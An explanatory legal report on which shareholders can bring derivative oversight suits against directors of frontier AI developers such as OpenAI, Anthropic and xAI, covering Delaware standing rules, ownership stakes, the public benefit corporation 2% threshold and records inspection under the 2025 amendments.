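# Who can sue the directors of privately held frontier AI developers

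## Derivative suits, oversight duties and the ownership of the AI developers

In American law, a corporation is a legal person separate from its shareholders, and a board of directors runs it. Directors owe the corporation a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the corporation and not for themselves. If directors breach a duty and the corporation loses money, the right to sue them belongs to the corporation. But the board decides whether the corporation sues, and boards rarely choose to sue their own members. Courts therefore allow a shareholder to bring a derivative suit on the corporation's behalf, usually against its directors. Any recovery goes to the corporation.

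Some derivative suits concern directors who stole or cheated. In an oversight claim, a shareholder instead alleges that directors in bad faith either failed to set up a system for monitoring serious risks or ignored the one they had. Lawyers also call this a Caremark claim, after the Delaware case that started it.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, look like natural targets for such a claim because their own executives say publicly that the technology could do great harm. Three of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. Until June 2026 all three were private, so their shares did not trade on a stock exchange and ordinary investors could not buy them. Anthropic and SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, have since listed, but OpenAI has not.

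The law of the state where a company is incorporated sets its directors' duties, wherever its offices are. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs most of the questions in this section.

### A derivative suit from start to finish

Tarn Systems, a hypothetical Delaware corporation, sells an AI model that controls chemical dosing at waterworks. Over eighteen months, Tarn's head of safety sends the board four memos, each reporting that the model sometimes exceeds the legal limit for chlorine. The minutes show that the directors received the memos and moved on to the sales figures. The model then overdoses a city's water supply, several hundred people fall ill, and Tarn pays regulators a $400 million penalty.

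Ruth Adler owns 1% of Tarn, and her shares have dropped in value. She cannot sue the directors on her own behalf for that drop, because her shares fell only because Tarn was harmed. Delaware judges ask who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery, and in this case Tarn did and Tarn would. Adler therefore has to sue on Tarn's behalf, as a derivative plaintiff.

The shareholder first uses her right to inspect certain company records to get the memos and minutes. Under the demand requirement, she must then either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. She argues that it would be futile because most of the directors would be voting on whether to sue themselves over conduct for which they could be personally liable. If the judge disagrees, the case ends without a ruling on whether the directors did wrong.

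Suppose the judge agrees with her. The suit goes ahead in the Delaware Court of Chancery, a business court that sits without juries, and after a year of exchanging documents the two sides settle for $80 million, which the directors' insurers pay. The judge has to approve the settlement. The money goes to Tarn, less a fee for Adler's lawyers of, say, $16 million. Adler receives no payment, but she owns 1% of a company that is $64 million better off, so her shares are worth perhaps $640,000 more. Shareholders who took no part in the suit gain in the same proportion.

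The people who drank the water get nothing from this suit either. They would have to bring their own claims against Tarn, and anything Tarn paid them would add to the loss that Adler could try to recover from the directors. A derivative suit covers harm to outsiders only to the extent that someone else has already made the company pay for it. Because the suit comes after the damage, it can prevent harm only by deterring directors who don't want to be sued.

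### What the shareholder has to prove

The oversight doctrine dates from 1996, when Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery approved a settlement involving Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a reporting system in place. He also called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. Under the settlement, Caremark received promises of better compliance but no money.

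Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and set out the two forms an oversight claim can take. The first is that the directors utterly failed to implement any reporting system or controls. The second is that they had a system but consciously failed to attend to it. In practice, this usually means that they received warnings, or "red flags", and knowingly did nothing. Adler's case against Tarn's board is about red flags. If the head of safety had no route to the board and no director had ever asked for a safety report, Adler would have argued that there was no system.

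A board can defend itself against the no-system claim fairly easily. In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million after failing to report suspicious transactions, but the shareholders lost because the bank had a compliance programme, even though it had plainly not worked. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes a law that would require AI startups to have a safety committee at board level. Such a law would make it harder for someone like Adler to argue that the directors had no system, because they could point to a committee that meets. But the committee's minutes are also where a shareholder would look for proof that the directors knew about a danger and let it continue.

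Both forms of oversight claim require bad faith. The shareholder has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and even gross negligence is not enough. Since directors seldom write down that they are ignoring a problem on purpose, plaintiffs have to argue from what the directors read and what they did next. A plaintiff has a decent case if the board received four memos about a problem and the minutes of four meetings don't mention it, but probably not if the board received one memo and discussed it without reaching a conclusion.

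A shareholder who meets this high bar also gets past the clauses that shield directors from damages. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company put a clause in its charter under which directors owe no damages for breaching the duty of care, however large the loss their carelessness causes. Most large companies have one. But the statute does not allow the clause to cover breaches of loyalty or acts that are not in good faith, and *Stone* placed oversight failures under the duty of loyalty.

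Delaware judges have been far more willing to find an oversight failure where a company broke the law than where it took a business risk that went badly. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warning signs in the mortgage market, reasoning that judging business risk is the directors' job. This limit may matter especially for AI, because a board that releases a dangerous model without breaking any rule could make the same defence. That defence is weaker now that there are some rules to break. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. But its penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, a tiny loss for these companies, so a shareholder would need to base a suit on some larger loss, such as damages paid to victims or a lost line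 of business.

### The argument from private ownership

The argument to be tested is that the oversight duty has no practical effect in a private company because the directors know that no one will sue them. Normally, only a shareholder can bring a derivative suit. A private company has few kinds of shareholder: founders, employees, investment funds, and strategic investors, meaning investors that are also suppliers, customers, partners or competitors of the company. According to the argument, each has some reason not to sue.

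A private company may have no shareholder like the public pension funds that sued Boeing's directors. After two 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, the funds brought an oversight claim, which the directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. The funds did no business with Boeing and had no seat on its board. They had bought their shares on the market, as anyone could.

A developer's investors may also sit on its board. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, usually insist on board seats, and Fan and Nguyen point out that a group of these firms often holds most of the votes as well. In one case they cite, a single firm ended up with more than 65% of a startup's stock and control of its board. If a firm in that position sued the directors, it would be suing its own partner.

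Still, a derivative suit needs only one willing plaintiff, so the reasons for not suing have to hold for every eligible shareholder, including any former engineer who left angry. Private ownership clearly does not rule out such suits, since a shareholder of a privately held ice-cream maker brought *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), probably the best-known modern oversight case. Oversight claims usually fail at listed companies too, so private ownership removes at most a fairly small chance of a successful suit.

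These shareholders also might not use a suit to make anyone safer. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately weakened their shareholders, on the theory that people who want profit and can sue for it threaten a safety mission. The chapter argues that the pressure came instead from groups it calls "superstakeholders". When the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft and the staff got him back within days. Microsoft was both an investor and a supplier, and many employees had a stake in future profits.

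If that is right, many of the people who could sue want the company to move faster. That is a good reason to doubt that they would complain about a reckless launch that made money, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would sue over one that lost money. Someone who cares only about profit can still resent a $400 million penalty, and an oversight claim requires a loss in any case.

### Who owns the three developers

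OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and for years its investors held rights to a capped share of profits in a subsidiary. In October 2025 it reorganised its ownership. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and the power to appoint the board. Investors and employees came out holding ordinary stock in a Delaware corporation, which is the important change here. OpenAI and Microsoft said at the time that Microsoft held roughly 27%, the foundation 26%, and employees, former employees and other investors the other 47%.

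Those percentages are now out of date. Quartz (2026) reported a $730 billion valuation for OpenAI in its latest funding round, while ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) gave $852 billion. The second figure is most likely higher because it includes $122 billion of new money. If so, the round diluted every earlier stake by about a seventh, leaving Microsoft with about 23% and the foundation with about 22%, assuming neither bought more. The Japanese group SoftBank is also one of OpenAI's biggest backers, according to The Decoder (2026).

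OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June 2026 but later postponed it. Asked in September whether a 2026 listing was ruled out, Altman answered "I would say not 2026" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*) and gave safety as the reason. In June, The Decoder had relayed a *New York Times* report that he was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. The company now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to a *Financial Times* report of 1 December that Faisal (2026) summarises in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. It is still selling shares privately and expects the buyers to include SoftBank again, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the venture firms Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz.

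Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Scripps News, 2026). Its final prospectus listed Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it could convert all of them. The seven co-founders have about 240 million shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Amazon's stake implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares, so each co-founder owns about 1.8% and together they own just under 13%.

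Control of Anthropic is separate from these stakes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the co-founders holds one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest, elects most of the directors.

xAI has changed shape most. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the public benefit form, and it had dropped the status by the following year. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired it in an all-share deal, so people who had owned part of an AI company now owned a smaller part of a rocket company. SpaceX priced its own share offering on 11 June 2026, according to Law360's *Gibson Dunn, Davis Polk Launch SpaceX's Record $75B IPO*, and its shares began trading that month. SpaceX had moved its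 incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Delaware's oversight cases do not bind a Texas court.

| Position on 5 December 2026 | Legal form | State of incorporation | Main holders | Listed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | Delaware | October 2025: Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation about 26%, employees and other investors about 47%; all since diluted | No; planned for the first half of 2027 |
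| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | At listing: Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, seven co-founders about 1.8% each | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary business corporation | Texas (SpaceX) | Before the merger with xAI: Elon Musk about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 |

OpenAI is the largest developer still privately held. At last report, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab in the United States, Mistral AI in France and DeepSeek in China were also private.

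## Which holders the law allows to sue

Delaware judges allow a derivative suit only from someone who was a stockholder when the directors did what she is complaining about, is one when she files the suit, and remains one until the case ends. Anyone else lacks standing, the right to bring a particular suit, and loses no matter what the directors did. This rule excludes people who have a lot to gain or lose from a company but own none of its shares. OpenAI's staff were in that position for years, and some people who thought they had bought into Anthropic before it listed may be in it now.

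According to H2O's *DGCL § 327*, a page from a free online casebook for law students, a stockholder with any number of shares can bring an ordinary derivative suit if she held them at the time of the wrong, so one share is enough. A seat on the board does not give a director the same right. Richard Schoon was a director of Troy Corporation, a private Delaware company, but owned no stock in it. He argued that his duties to the company should let him sue his fellow directors on its behalf, and the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008). A director without stock in an AI developer who thinks her colleagues are ignoring a danger may therefore be worse placed to sue than an engineer with one share.

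### Owning shares when the directors did wrong

The second test is in section 327 of the Delaware Code, *Stockholder's derivative action; allegation of stock ownership*. The plaintiff has to state that she was a stockholder "at the time of the transaction" she complains of, or that her shares came to her later "by operation of law", such as through inheritance. If Ruth Adler died and her daughter inherited her shares, the daughter could sue Tarn's directors over the chlorine memos, but a stranger who bought the same shares after the accident could not. Delaware adopted the rule in 1945 to stop people from buying shares to sue over past events, as Chancellor William Quillen explained in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Harff v. Kerkorian* (1974).

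Judges therefore have to decide when the wrong occurred, and they tend to choose an early date. SmileDirectClub, which sold teeth aligners, had agreed to a sale of stock by insiders that took effect only after the company listed. Delaware Litigation (2021), a legal blog, reports that Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn dated the wrong from the day the board approved the sale. By the same reasoning, if an AI developer's board approves a model's release in May and the model comes out in August, someone who buys shares in July has probably bought them too late to sue over the decision.

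An oversight failure is harder to date because it is inaction, often lasting years. Tarn's board ignored four memos over eighteen months. An investor who bought shares after the second memo could argue that the directors wronged the company again each time they ignored a new one. A judge would probably let her sue over the third and fourth memos, and she could use the first two as evidence of what the directors knew.

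### Keeping the shares until the case ends

The third test comes from a court decision, the Delaware Supreme Court's *Lewis v. Anderson* (1984). In July 1981 Harry Lewis sued the directors of the oil company Conoco over contracts that promised nine senior people an estimated $5 million if, among other things, they lost their jobs or an outsider bought a fifth of the company. DuPont took Conoco over that September, and Lewis's Conoco shares became DuPont shares. The court ruled that the claim now belonged to the merged Conoco, whose only shareholder was DuPont, so Lewis could no longer pursue it. Conoco could have, but it had joined the directors in asking the judge to dismiss the case.

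A stockholder who sells her shares loses her standing in the same way. Staff at private AI developers often sell their shares through tender offers, organised sales in which holders may sell to approved buyers. An engineer who sells in a tender offer loses the right to sue over anything the directors did while she worked there, unless she keeps at least one share.

*Lewis* left two exceptions for mergers. A stockholder keeps her standing if the merger is really a reorganisation that leaves her with the same stake in the same business, or if the people in charge arranged the merger merely to get rid of the lawsuit. Both exceptions came up in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Harris v. Harris* (2023), which concerned a private family company that collected about $100 million a year in royalties on an epilepsy drug. Three of the founder's five children alleged that their mother, who controlled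 the company, and her advisers had drained millions from it. In April 2019 one son's lawyer started asking questions at the annual meeting. Five weeks later the company merged into a New Jersey shell company.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster found that he could have applied either exception. But the children relied mainly on a different argument, that the merger itself was unfair because it took away a valuable lawsuit and gave them nothing for it. He dismissed their derivative claims about events before the merger but let them continue with their challenge to the merger, in which the court would value the lost lawsuit like any other asset.

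This third route probably wouldn't help many shareholders of a large AI developer. The lost claim has to be viable, the buyer has to be unlikely to pursue it, and the claim's value has to be material to the merger. Laster suggested 0.5% to 1% of the merger price as a rule of thumb for materiality. In a $200 billion merger, the claim would have to be worth at least $1 billion, about four times what Boeing's directors settled for.

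xAI's former shareholders are in much the same position as Lewis. The merger with SpaceX turned their xAI shares into SpaceX shares, and any claim against xAI's directors stayed with xAI. (Nevada law governs xAI, but courts there take a similar line on mergers.) They may still have a roundabout way to sue. After Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch in 2009, the Delaware courts had to consider "double derivative" suits, in which shareholders of the parent try to make it force its subsidiary to sue. In *Lambrecht v. O'Neal* (2010), the state's Supreme Court accepted such suits, even from people who had owned no shares in the parent when the wrong took place. However, SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so a judge there could take a different view.

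### Shares, options, stock units and notes

A stockholder does not need voting rights to have standing to bring a derivative suit. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's registration statement, this stock carries the same rights as the ordinary Class A stock except for voting and conversion. As stockholders, either company could bring a derivative suit. So could a holder of preferred stock, the kind investors in private funding rounds usually receive, which gets paid before common stock if the company is sold or wound up.

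Anthropic also has three classes of stock with no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T, the co-founders' company holds Class F, and Anthropic planned to issue Class E to all its other employees. These holders are stockholders in name, but they may not have standing to sue. In *Harff*, Quillen quoted a federal judge who tied the right to sue to ownership, because whatever the company recovers belongs partly to the shareholder. That reasoning is hard to apply to someone whose share can never pay her anything. If Class E stock did give standing, nearly every Anthropic employee could sue, and the directors would surely contest it.

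*Harff* is also the main authority on people who might own shares later. The plaintiffs held debentures, a type of bond, issued by the film company MGM. They argued that being able to convert these into MGM stock set them apart from ordinary lenders. Quillen disagreed, adopting another court's reasoning that a bond doesn't become stock just because its holder can convert it, any more than cash becomes stock because its holder can buy some. Amazon's convertible notes therefore add nothing to the standing it already has from its shares. An investor with only notes could not sue unless the company became insolvent, when Delaware lets creditors bring derivative suits.

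The same opinion treats the holder of a stock option, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, as an outsider. She becomes a stockholder when she exercises the option, but under section 327 she can sue only over what the directors do from then on. An employee who exercises her options after spotting a problem therefore cannot sue over what the directors had already done.

*Harff* does not mention restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once set conditions are met and were rare in 1974. An employee with unvested units has even less than an option holder, since she can't pay to turn them into shares, so a judge would almost certainly rule that she has no standing. Many private companies require both that the employee stay for a certain time and that the company list its shares or be sold, so an engineer could work for five years without owning a share. Her best argument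 would come once every condition was met and the company was slow to deliver the shares, because Delaware counts an "equitable owner" as a stockholder.

That phrase mostly covers people whose shares a broker or trustee holds for them, which is how nearly everyone owns listed stock. It probably doesn't cover investors in a special purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity that holds a company's shares for a group of people. These investors own part of the SPV, which owns the shares. The SPV can sue as a stockholder, but its manager normally decides whether it does.

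### Buyers who may own nothing

Some people who paid for a stake in Anthropic while it was private may have even less than an interest in an SPV. In *Unauthorized Anthropic stock sales and investment scams*, a notice first published in February, Anthropic (2026) warned that any sale of its stock without its board's approval was void. It said that a buyer in an unapproved sale "would have no stockholder rights" and that it did not let SPVs acquire its shares. The warning also covered forward contracts (promises to hand over shares later) and tokenised securities (digital tokens meant to track a share). Anthropic told readers to assume that any offer to invest in it, even indirectly, was invalid.

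Many people, and even institutions, may wrongly think they own Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). The May version of Anthropic's warning about secondary share sales named eight trading platforms, including the well-known Forge and Hiive. Quartz (2026) reported that Forge objected to being listed and said it never moves private shares without the company's approval. Hiive also defended its transfers. A later version names only Unicorns Exchange, though Anthropic adds that removing a firm from the list doesn't mean it approves of that firm.

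Anthropic calls these transfers void, but a court might not always agree. Under section 202 of Delaware's corporation law, a limit on transfers generally binds a buyer only if the share certificate or an official notice states it conspicuously, or if she actually knows about it. A buyer who didn't know about the limit might persuade a judge that she owns her shares. But it is harder to claim ignorance after a public warning, and ignorance wouldn't help someone who bought into an SPV, because she never bought Anthropic shares.

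If Anthropic is right, the seller in these sales keeps standing to sue because she is still the stockholder on the company's books, but she has no reason to sue because she already has her money. The buyer would bear the loss if the directors damaged the company, but no court would hear her derivative suit. Since the listing, anyone can buy Anthropic shares that give standing, but only for wrongs that come after the purchase.

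### OpenAI's profit participation units

Until October 2025, OpenAI's business was a limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC has members instead of stockholders, and they run it under a contract called an operating agreement. OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of future profits.

Section 327 covers corporations, and Delaware's LLC statute has a similar rule. A member, or someone who has been assigned a member's interest, can bring a derivative suit if she held the interest when the wrong occurred and when she sued. OpenAI's unit holders might have qualified, but staff and many investors held their interests through a holding company above the operating business. An employee with a complaint about the business would therefore have had to sue through two layers of companies.

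There might also have been no duty for her to enforce. A corporation's charter can't excuse disloyalty, but an LLC's operating agreement can remove all of the managers' duties, including loyalty, except the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. That covenant is a narrow rule that stops one party from cheating the other out of what the contract was plainly meant to give. OpenAI did not publish its agreement, but it publicly told investors that its duty to its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, which suggests that it owed unit holders rather little.

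Delaware also offers a public benefit version of the LLC. Under section 18-1206 of the Delaware Code, members or assignees with at least 2% of the profit interests can sue the managers of such a company for failing to balance the interests they are supposed to serve. OpenAI called its LLC a "capped-profit" company, so this section probably never applied to it.

The units became stock when OpenAI reorganised. Former unit holders who still have that stock clearly have standing to sue over anything the directors have done since. To sue over earlier events, they would have to argue that the conversion was only a reorganisation, as in *Harris*, where each old share became one new share and nobody's stake changed. That argument is weaker at OpenAI because the parties negotiated new percentages and removed the caps on investors' profits. Delaware judges also usually apply a three-year time limit,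 so it is probably too late to sue over anything before December 2023, including the week the board fired Altman.

| What the person holds | Can she bring a derivative suit? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common or preferred shares, voting or non-voting | Yes | She is a stockholder, and votes are irrelevant |
| Shares in a broker's or trustee's name | Yes | Delaware treats her as the equitable owner |
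| Anthropic's Class T, F or E stock | Unclear | It is stock in name but carries no claim on profits |
| Options | Not until she exercises them, and then only over later wrongs | An option is a right to buy, not a share |
| Unvested restricted stock units | Almost certainly not | The company has not yet delivered any shares |
| Convertible notes | Not until she converts them, unless the company is insolvent | She is a lender |
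| An interest in an SPV | Probably not | The SPV is the stockholder, and its manager decides |
| Anthropic stock bought without the board's approval | Not if Anthropic is right that the sale was void | The seller is still the stockholder |
| OpenAI profit participation units, before October 2025 | Possibly | The agreement may have removed the duties she would sue over |
| OpenAI stock received for those units | Yes for later wrongs, doubtful for earlier ones | The conversion changed people's relative stakes |

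### The 2% rule for public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and shareholders need a minimum holding to bring one kind of suit against their directors. Section 365, in the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of the Delaware Code, requires their boards to balance profit with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Section 367 limits who can sue over that balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. They must also satisfy section 327.

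OpenAI was recently raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), which would make a two per cent stake worth $25 billion. The statutory threshold is measured in shares, not dollars, so the exact figure depends on what each class is worth. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation easily meet the threshold, and SoftBank almost certainly does. Employees are allowed to pool their shares, but reaching $25 billion would take 2,500 employees with $10 million each.

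At a listed company of the same value, one person with $2 million in stock could bring the suit, so the private company's threshold is 12,500 times higher. The thresholds are the same for companies worth $100 million or less. One unhappy investor could plausibly own 2% of a small private company, but the legislators who wrote the rule in 2013 probably did not anticipate a private company worth more than a trillion dollars.

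An investor can't avoid the minimum by calling her suit something other than derivative. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), an earlier version of section 367, said only that holders with 2% "may maintain a derivative lawsuit", which left room to argue that a smaller holder could sue in her own name. An amendment in 2020 closed that gap. According to Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020), a guide for practising lawyers, the new version covers individual claims, derivative claims and any other type.

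A plaintiff with $25 billion in shares would still find it hard to win. Section 365 protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal conflict, unless the decision was so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict who fail to balance have not acted in bad faith, so the usual charter clause would shield them from damages. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the company affects, so the public cannot sue under them.

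Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, note that any duties directors at OpenAI and Anthropic owe investors do not stop them from putting the mission ahead of profit. Fried and Reiter worry about boards that sacrifice too much profit, but section 365 gives a board much the same freedom to put profit ahead of safety, as long as it has considered the question and has no conflict of interest.

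### Oversight claim or balancing claim

A small shareholder can sue over safety by bringing an oversight claim, which has no minimum holding, but a balancing claim at OpenAI requires about $25 billion in shares.

Directors sued for neglecting safety could argue that the suit is a balancing claim, because the duty in section 365 covers everything a public benefit corporation's board does and the shareholder is really accusing them of giving too little weight to the people the company affects. If the judge agreed, a small shareholder's suit would fail for two reasons. She would not own the 2% of shares needed to bring a balancing claim, and the directors' failure would not count as bad faith, which every oversight claim requires.

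The shareholder's argument is stronger, at least when the company has broken the law. Section 367 applies only to suits "to enforce the balancing requirement", and oversight duties are older than that requirement and apply to every Delaware corporation. Section 361 makes public benefit corporations subject to the rest of the corporation law except where the subchapter adds to it or differs from it. It would also be odd if promising to look after the public made a company harder to sue for ignoring its own lawbreaking. Section 365 protects decisions that directors made on good information, so it does not protect directors who ignored four memos.

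Suppose Tarn were a private public benefit corporation. Its directors learned from the memos that the model was exceeding the legal limit for chlorine, and they did nothing. That looks like an oversight claim, and Adler could bring it with one share. Now suppose the doses were legal, but the head of safety warned that they were making kidney patients ill. The directors discussed the warning, worked out that a fix would lose Tarn two contracts, and carried on. Adler would then be claiming that they struck the wrong balance, and her 1% would not be enough. If she called it an oversight claim anyway, the directors would answer that they had considered the warning and taken a lawful business risk.

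A former OpenAI engineer with a single share could probably sue the directors for knowingly letting the company break California's safety law, if the company had suffered a loss worth suing over. If the directors had instead weighed a warning that a new model was dangerous and then lawfully released it, she would need to find other shareholders with about $25 billion in stock before she could sue. Delaware's courts do not appear to have settled how to classify cases between these two, such as when a board never discusses a serious but lawful danger.

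## Getting company records and getting past the board

In most American lawsuits, the plaintiff files a complaint and then gets to see the other side's documents. A derivative plaintiff needs many of those documents before she files, because Court of Chancery Rule 23.1 requires her complaint to give specific facts showing that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. She normally gets no documents through the lawsuit until a judge finds those facts sufficient. In an oversight case, the minutes of board meetings are usually the best evidence of what the directors knew and did.

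A shareholder in a listed company knows when to start investigating, because the company has to publish its accounts, describe its main risks and report major events within days, and a sharp fall in its share price is easy to see. OpenAI has none of these obligations while it is private, and investors set its price only when it raises money or arranges a sale of shares. Federal rules require a private company that issues its staff more than $10 million of stock in a year to show them financial statements and a description of the risks. But the company can do so in confidence, and it doesn't have to include anything about board meetings.

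A former engineer may know far more about a model's dangers than a pension fund would, but she probably doesn't know whether anyone told the board about them.

### Making an inspection demand

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives any stockholder of a Delaware corporation, private or listed, the right to inspect certain records, even if she owns only one share. She must send the company a written demand, under oath, stating which records she wants and why. If the company refuses or doesn't answer within five business days, she can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection. She must still own shares when she sues. In April 2026 the court dismissed a case because a merger had cancelled the stockholder's shares after he sent his demand but before he sued, according to Sidley's *Timing Is Everything*.

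A demand for company records can fail because of paperwork mistakes. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* describes failed demands by stockholders of FloSports, a private company that had allegedly stopped holding stockholder meetings and sharing its finances. Their lawyer emailed the first demand on behalf of an unnamed "group of investors", without an oath, a power of attorney or proof that they owned shares. For the second demand, the stockholders signed their sworn statements about two weeks before the lawyer signed the demand. They also tried to add a new demand to their lawsuit before the company's five days to answer had run out. The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) ruled that neither shortcut met the statute's requirements, so the stockholders got no inspection.

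The stockholder also needs a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to her interest as a stockholder. Valuing her shares and investigating mismanagement both qualify. But to investigate, she needs a credible basis, which is some evidence that wrongdoing may have happened. In *Seinfeld v. Verizon* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court turned down a stockholder who thought Verizon had overpaid its executives but admitted he had no evidence of wrongdoing. The standard is still low, and since *AmerisourceBergen v. Lebanon County* (2020), a stockholder hasn't had to show that the suspected wrongdoing would support a successful lawsuit.

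News reports may be enough to support a demand for records, which helps shareholders of a company that the press covers as closely as OpenAI. In *Paramount Global v. Rhode Island*, a minority stockholder demanded records after reports suggested that the media company's controller had blocked a sale. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in March 2026 that "sufficiently reliable hearsay" can supply a credible basis, according to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026). The court also allowed evidence that emerged after the demand, though only in exceptional circumstances. The justices split 3-2, which *Hindsight Is 20/20* (Rosenello and Brown, 2026) calls very rare in a records dispute.

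A shareholder probably wouldn't have a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing from a report that OpenAI's staff are frightened of a new model, since a company can lawfully release a frightening product. A report that the company had skipped a test required by its own published safety framework would be much stronger evidence, because skipping the test would violate California's SB 53.

### What a shareholder can see since 2025

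Before 2025, the statute did not define "books and records", and judges could order a company to hand over emails if its formal board papers weren't enough. Perkins Coie (2025) traces this to *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019). Palantir, a data-analysis company, was private at the time and had done some of the relevant business by email.

Delaware narrowed the right to inspect company records in March 2025. The General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), usually called SB 21, limits a normal inspection to nine kinds of record. Two matter most for an oversight claim, namely the minutes and other records of the board and its committees, and materials given to them "in connection with actions taken". The other seven are the charter, the bylaws, certain agreements with stockholders, directors' and officers' independence questionnaires, and three years of annual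 accounts, stockholder minutes and messages to stockholders. The new rules apply to demands made after 17 February 2025.

That last phrase could limit access to records when the directors did nothing. Tarn could argue that the four safety memos weren't connected with any action, so Ruth Adler can have the minutes but not the memos. She would answer that receiving a report at a meeting is part of the board's work, and that the legislature can't have meant to exclude warnings that a board ignored. Her reading is more sensible, but Tarn's follows the statute's wording more closely.

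A judge can order records beyond the list in two situations. If the company has no board minutes, stockholder minutes or annual accounts, the judge can order their "functional equivalent", as far as the stockholder's purpose requires. To get any other record, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that the record is necessary and essential.

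| Record at a private company | On the 2025 list? | What the shareholder has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board minutes | Yes | A proper purpose, and that the minutes specifically relate to it |
| Papers the board used for a decision | Yes | The same |
| A warning the board ignored | Arguable | The same if it is on the list, otherwise a compelling need |
| Directors' emails, where the board kept no minutes | No, but a judge can order them as a substitute | That they are necessary and essential |
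| Directors' emails, where the board kept minutes | No | A compelling need, and clear and convincing evidence that they are essential |
| Safety tests that never reached the board | No | The same compelling need and evidence |
| Directors' independence questionnaires | Yes, if the company has them | A proper purpose; a judge can order substitutes only at listed companies |

A board may therefore have to hand over its emails if it keeps no minutes, though even very short minutes may spare it from doing so. But a judge may infer that the directors never discussed whatever the minutes leave out, so full minutes are safest. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) says that companies with thorough board records will benefit most from the amendments.

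The company can also require the stockholder to agree that everything it gives her counts as part of any complaint she later files. If Adler quotes the line in the minutes recording a safety memo, Tarn's lawyers can point the judge to the next page, which shows that the directors discussed the memo for an hour. The company can demand confidentiality too, so an engineer who finds something alarming in the minutes may not be free to publish it.

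Directors have much wider rights to company records under section 220, and a company that refuses a director's request has to prove that her purpose is improper. But a director who owns no stock can't use what she finds to bring her own derivative suit, as Richard Schoon's earlier case showed.

### How the courts have ruled on the amendments

The first decisions under SB 21 came from magistrates, judicial officers of the Court of Chancery whose reports a vice chancellor can review. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) covers *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project*, decided on 8 December 2025, in which a stockholder wanted to value his shares. The magistrate decided what counts as a compelling need by borrowing from the rules on when a party to a lawsuit can see the opposing lawyers' working papers.

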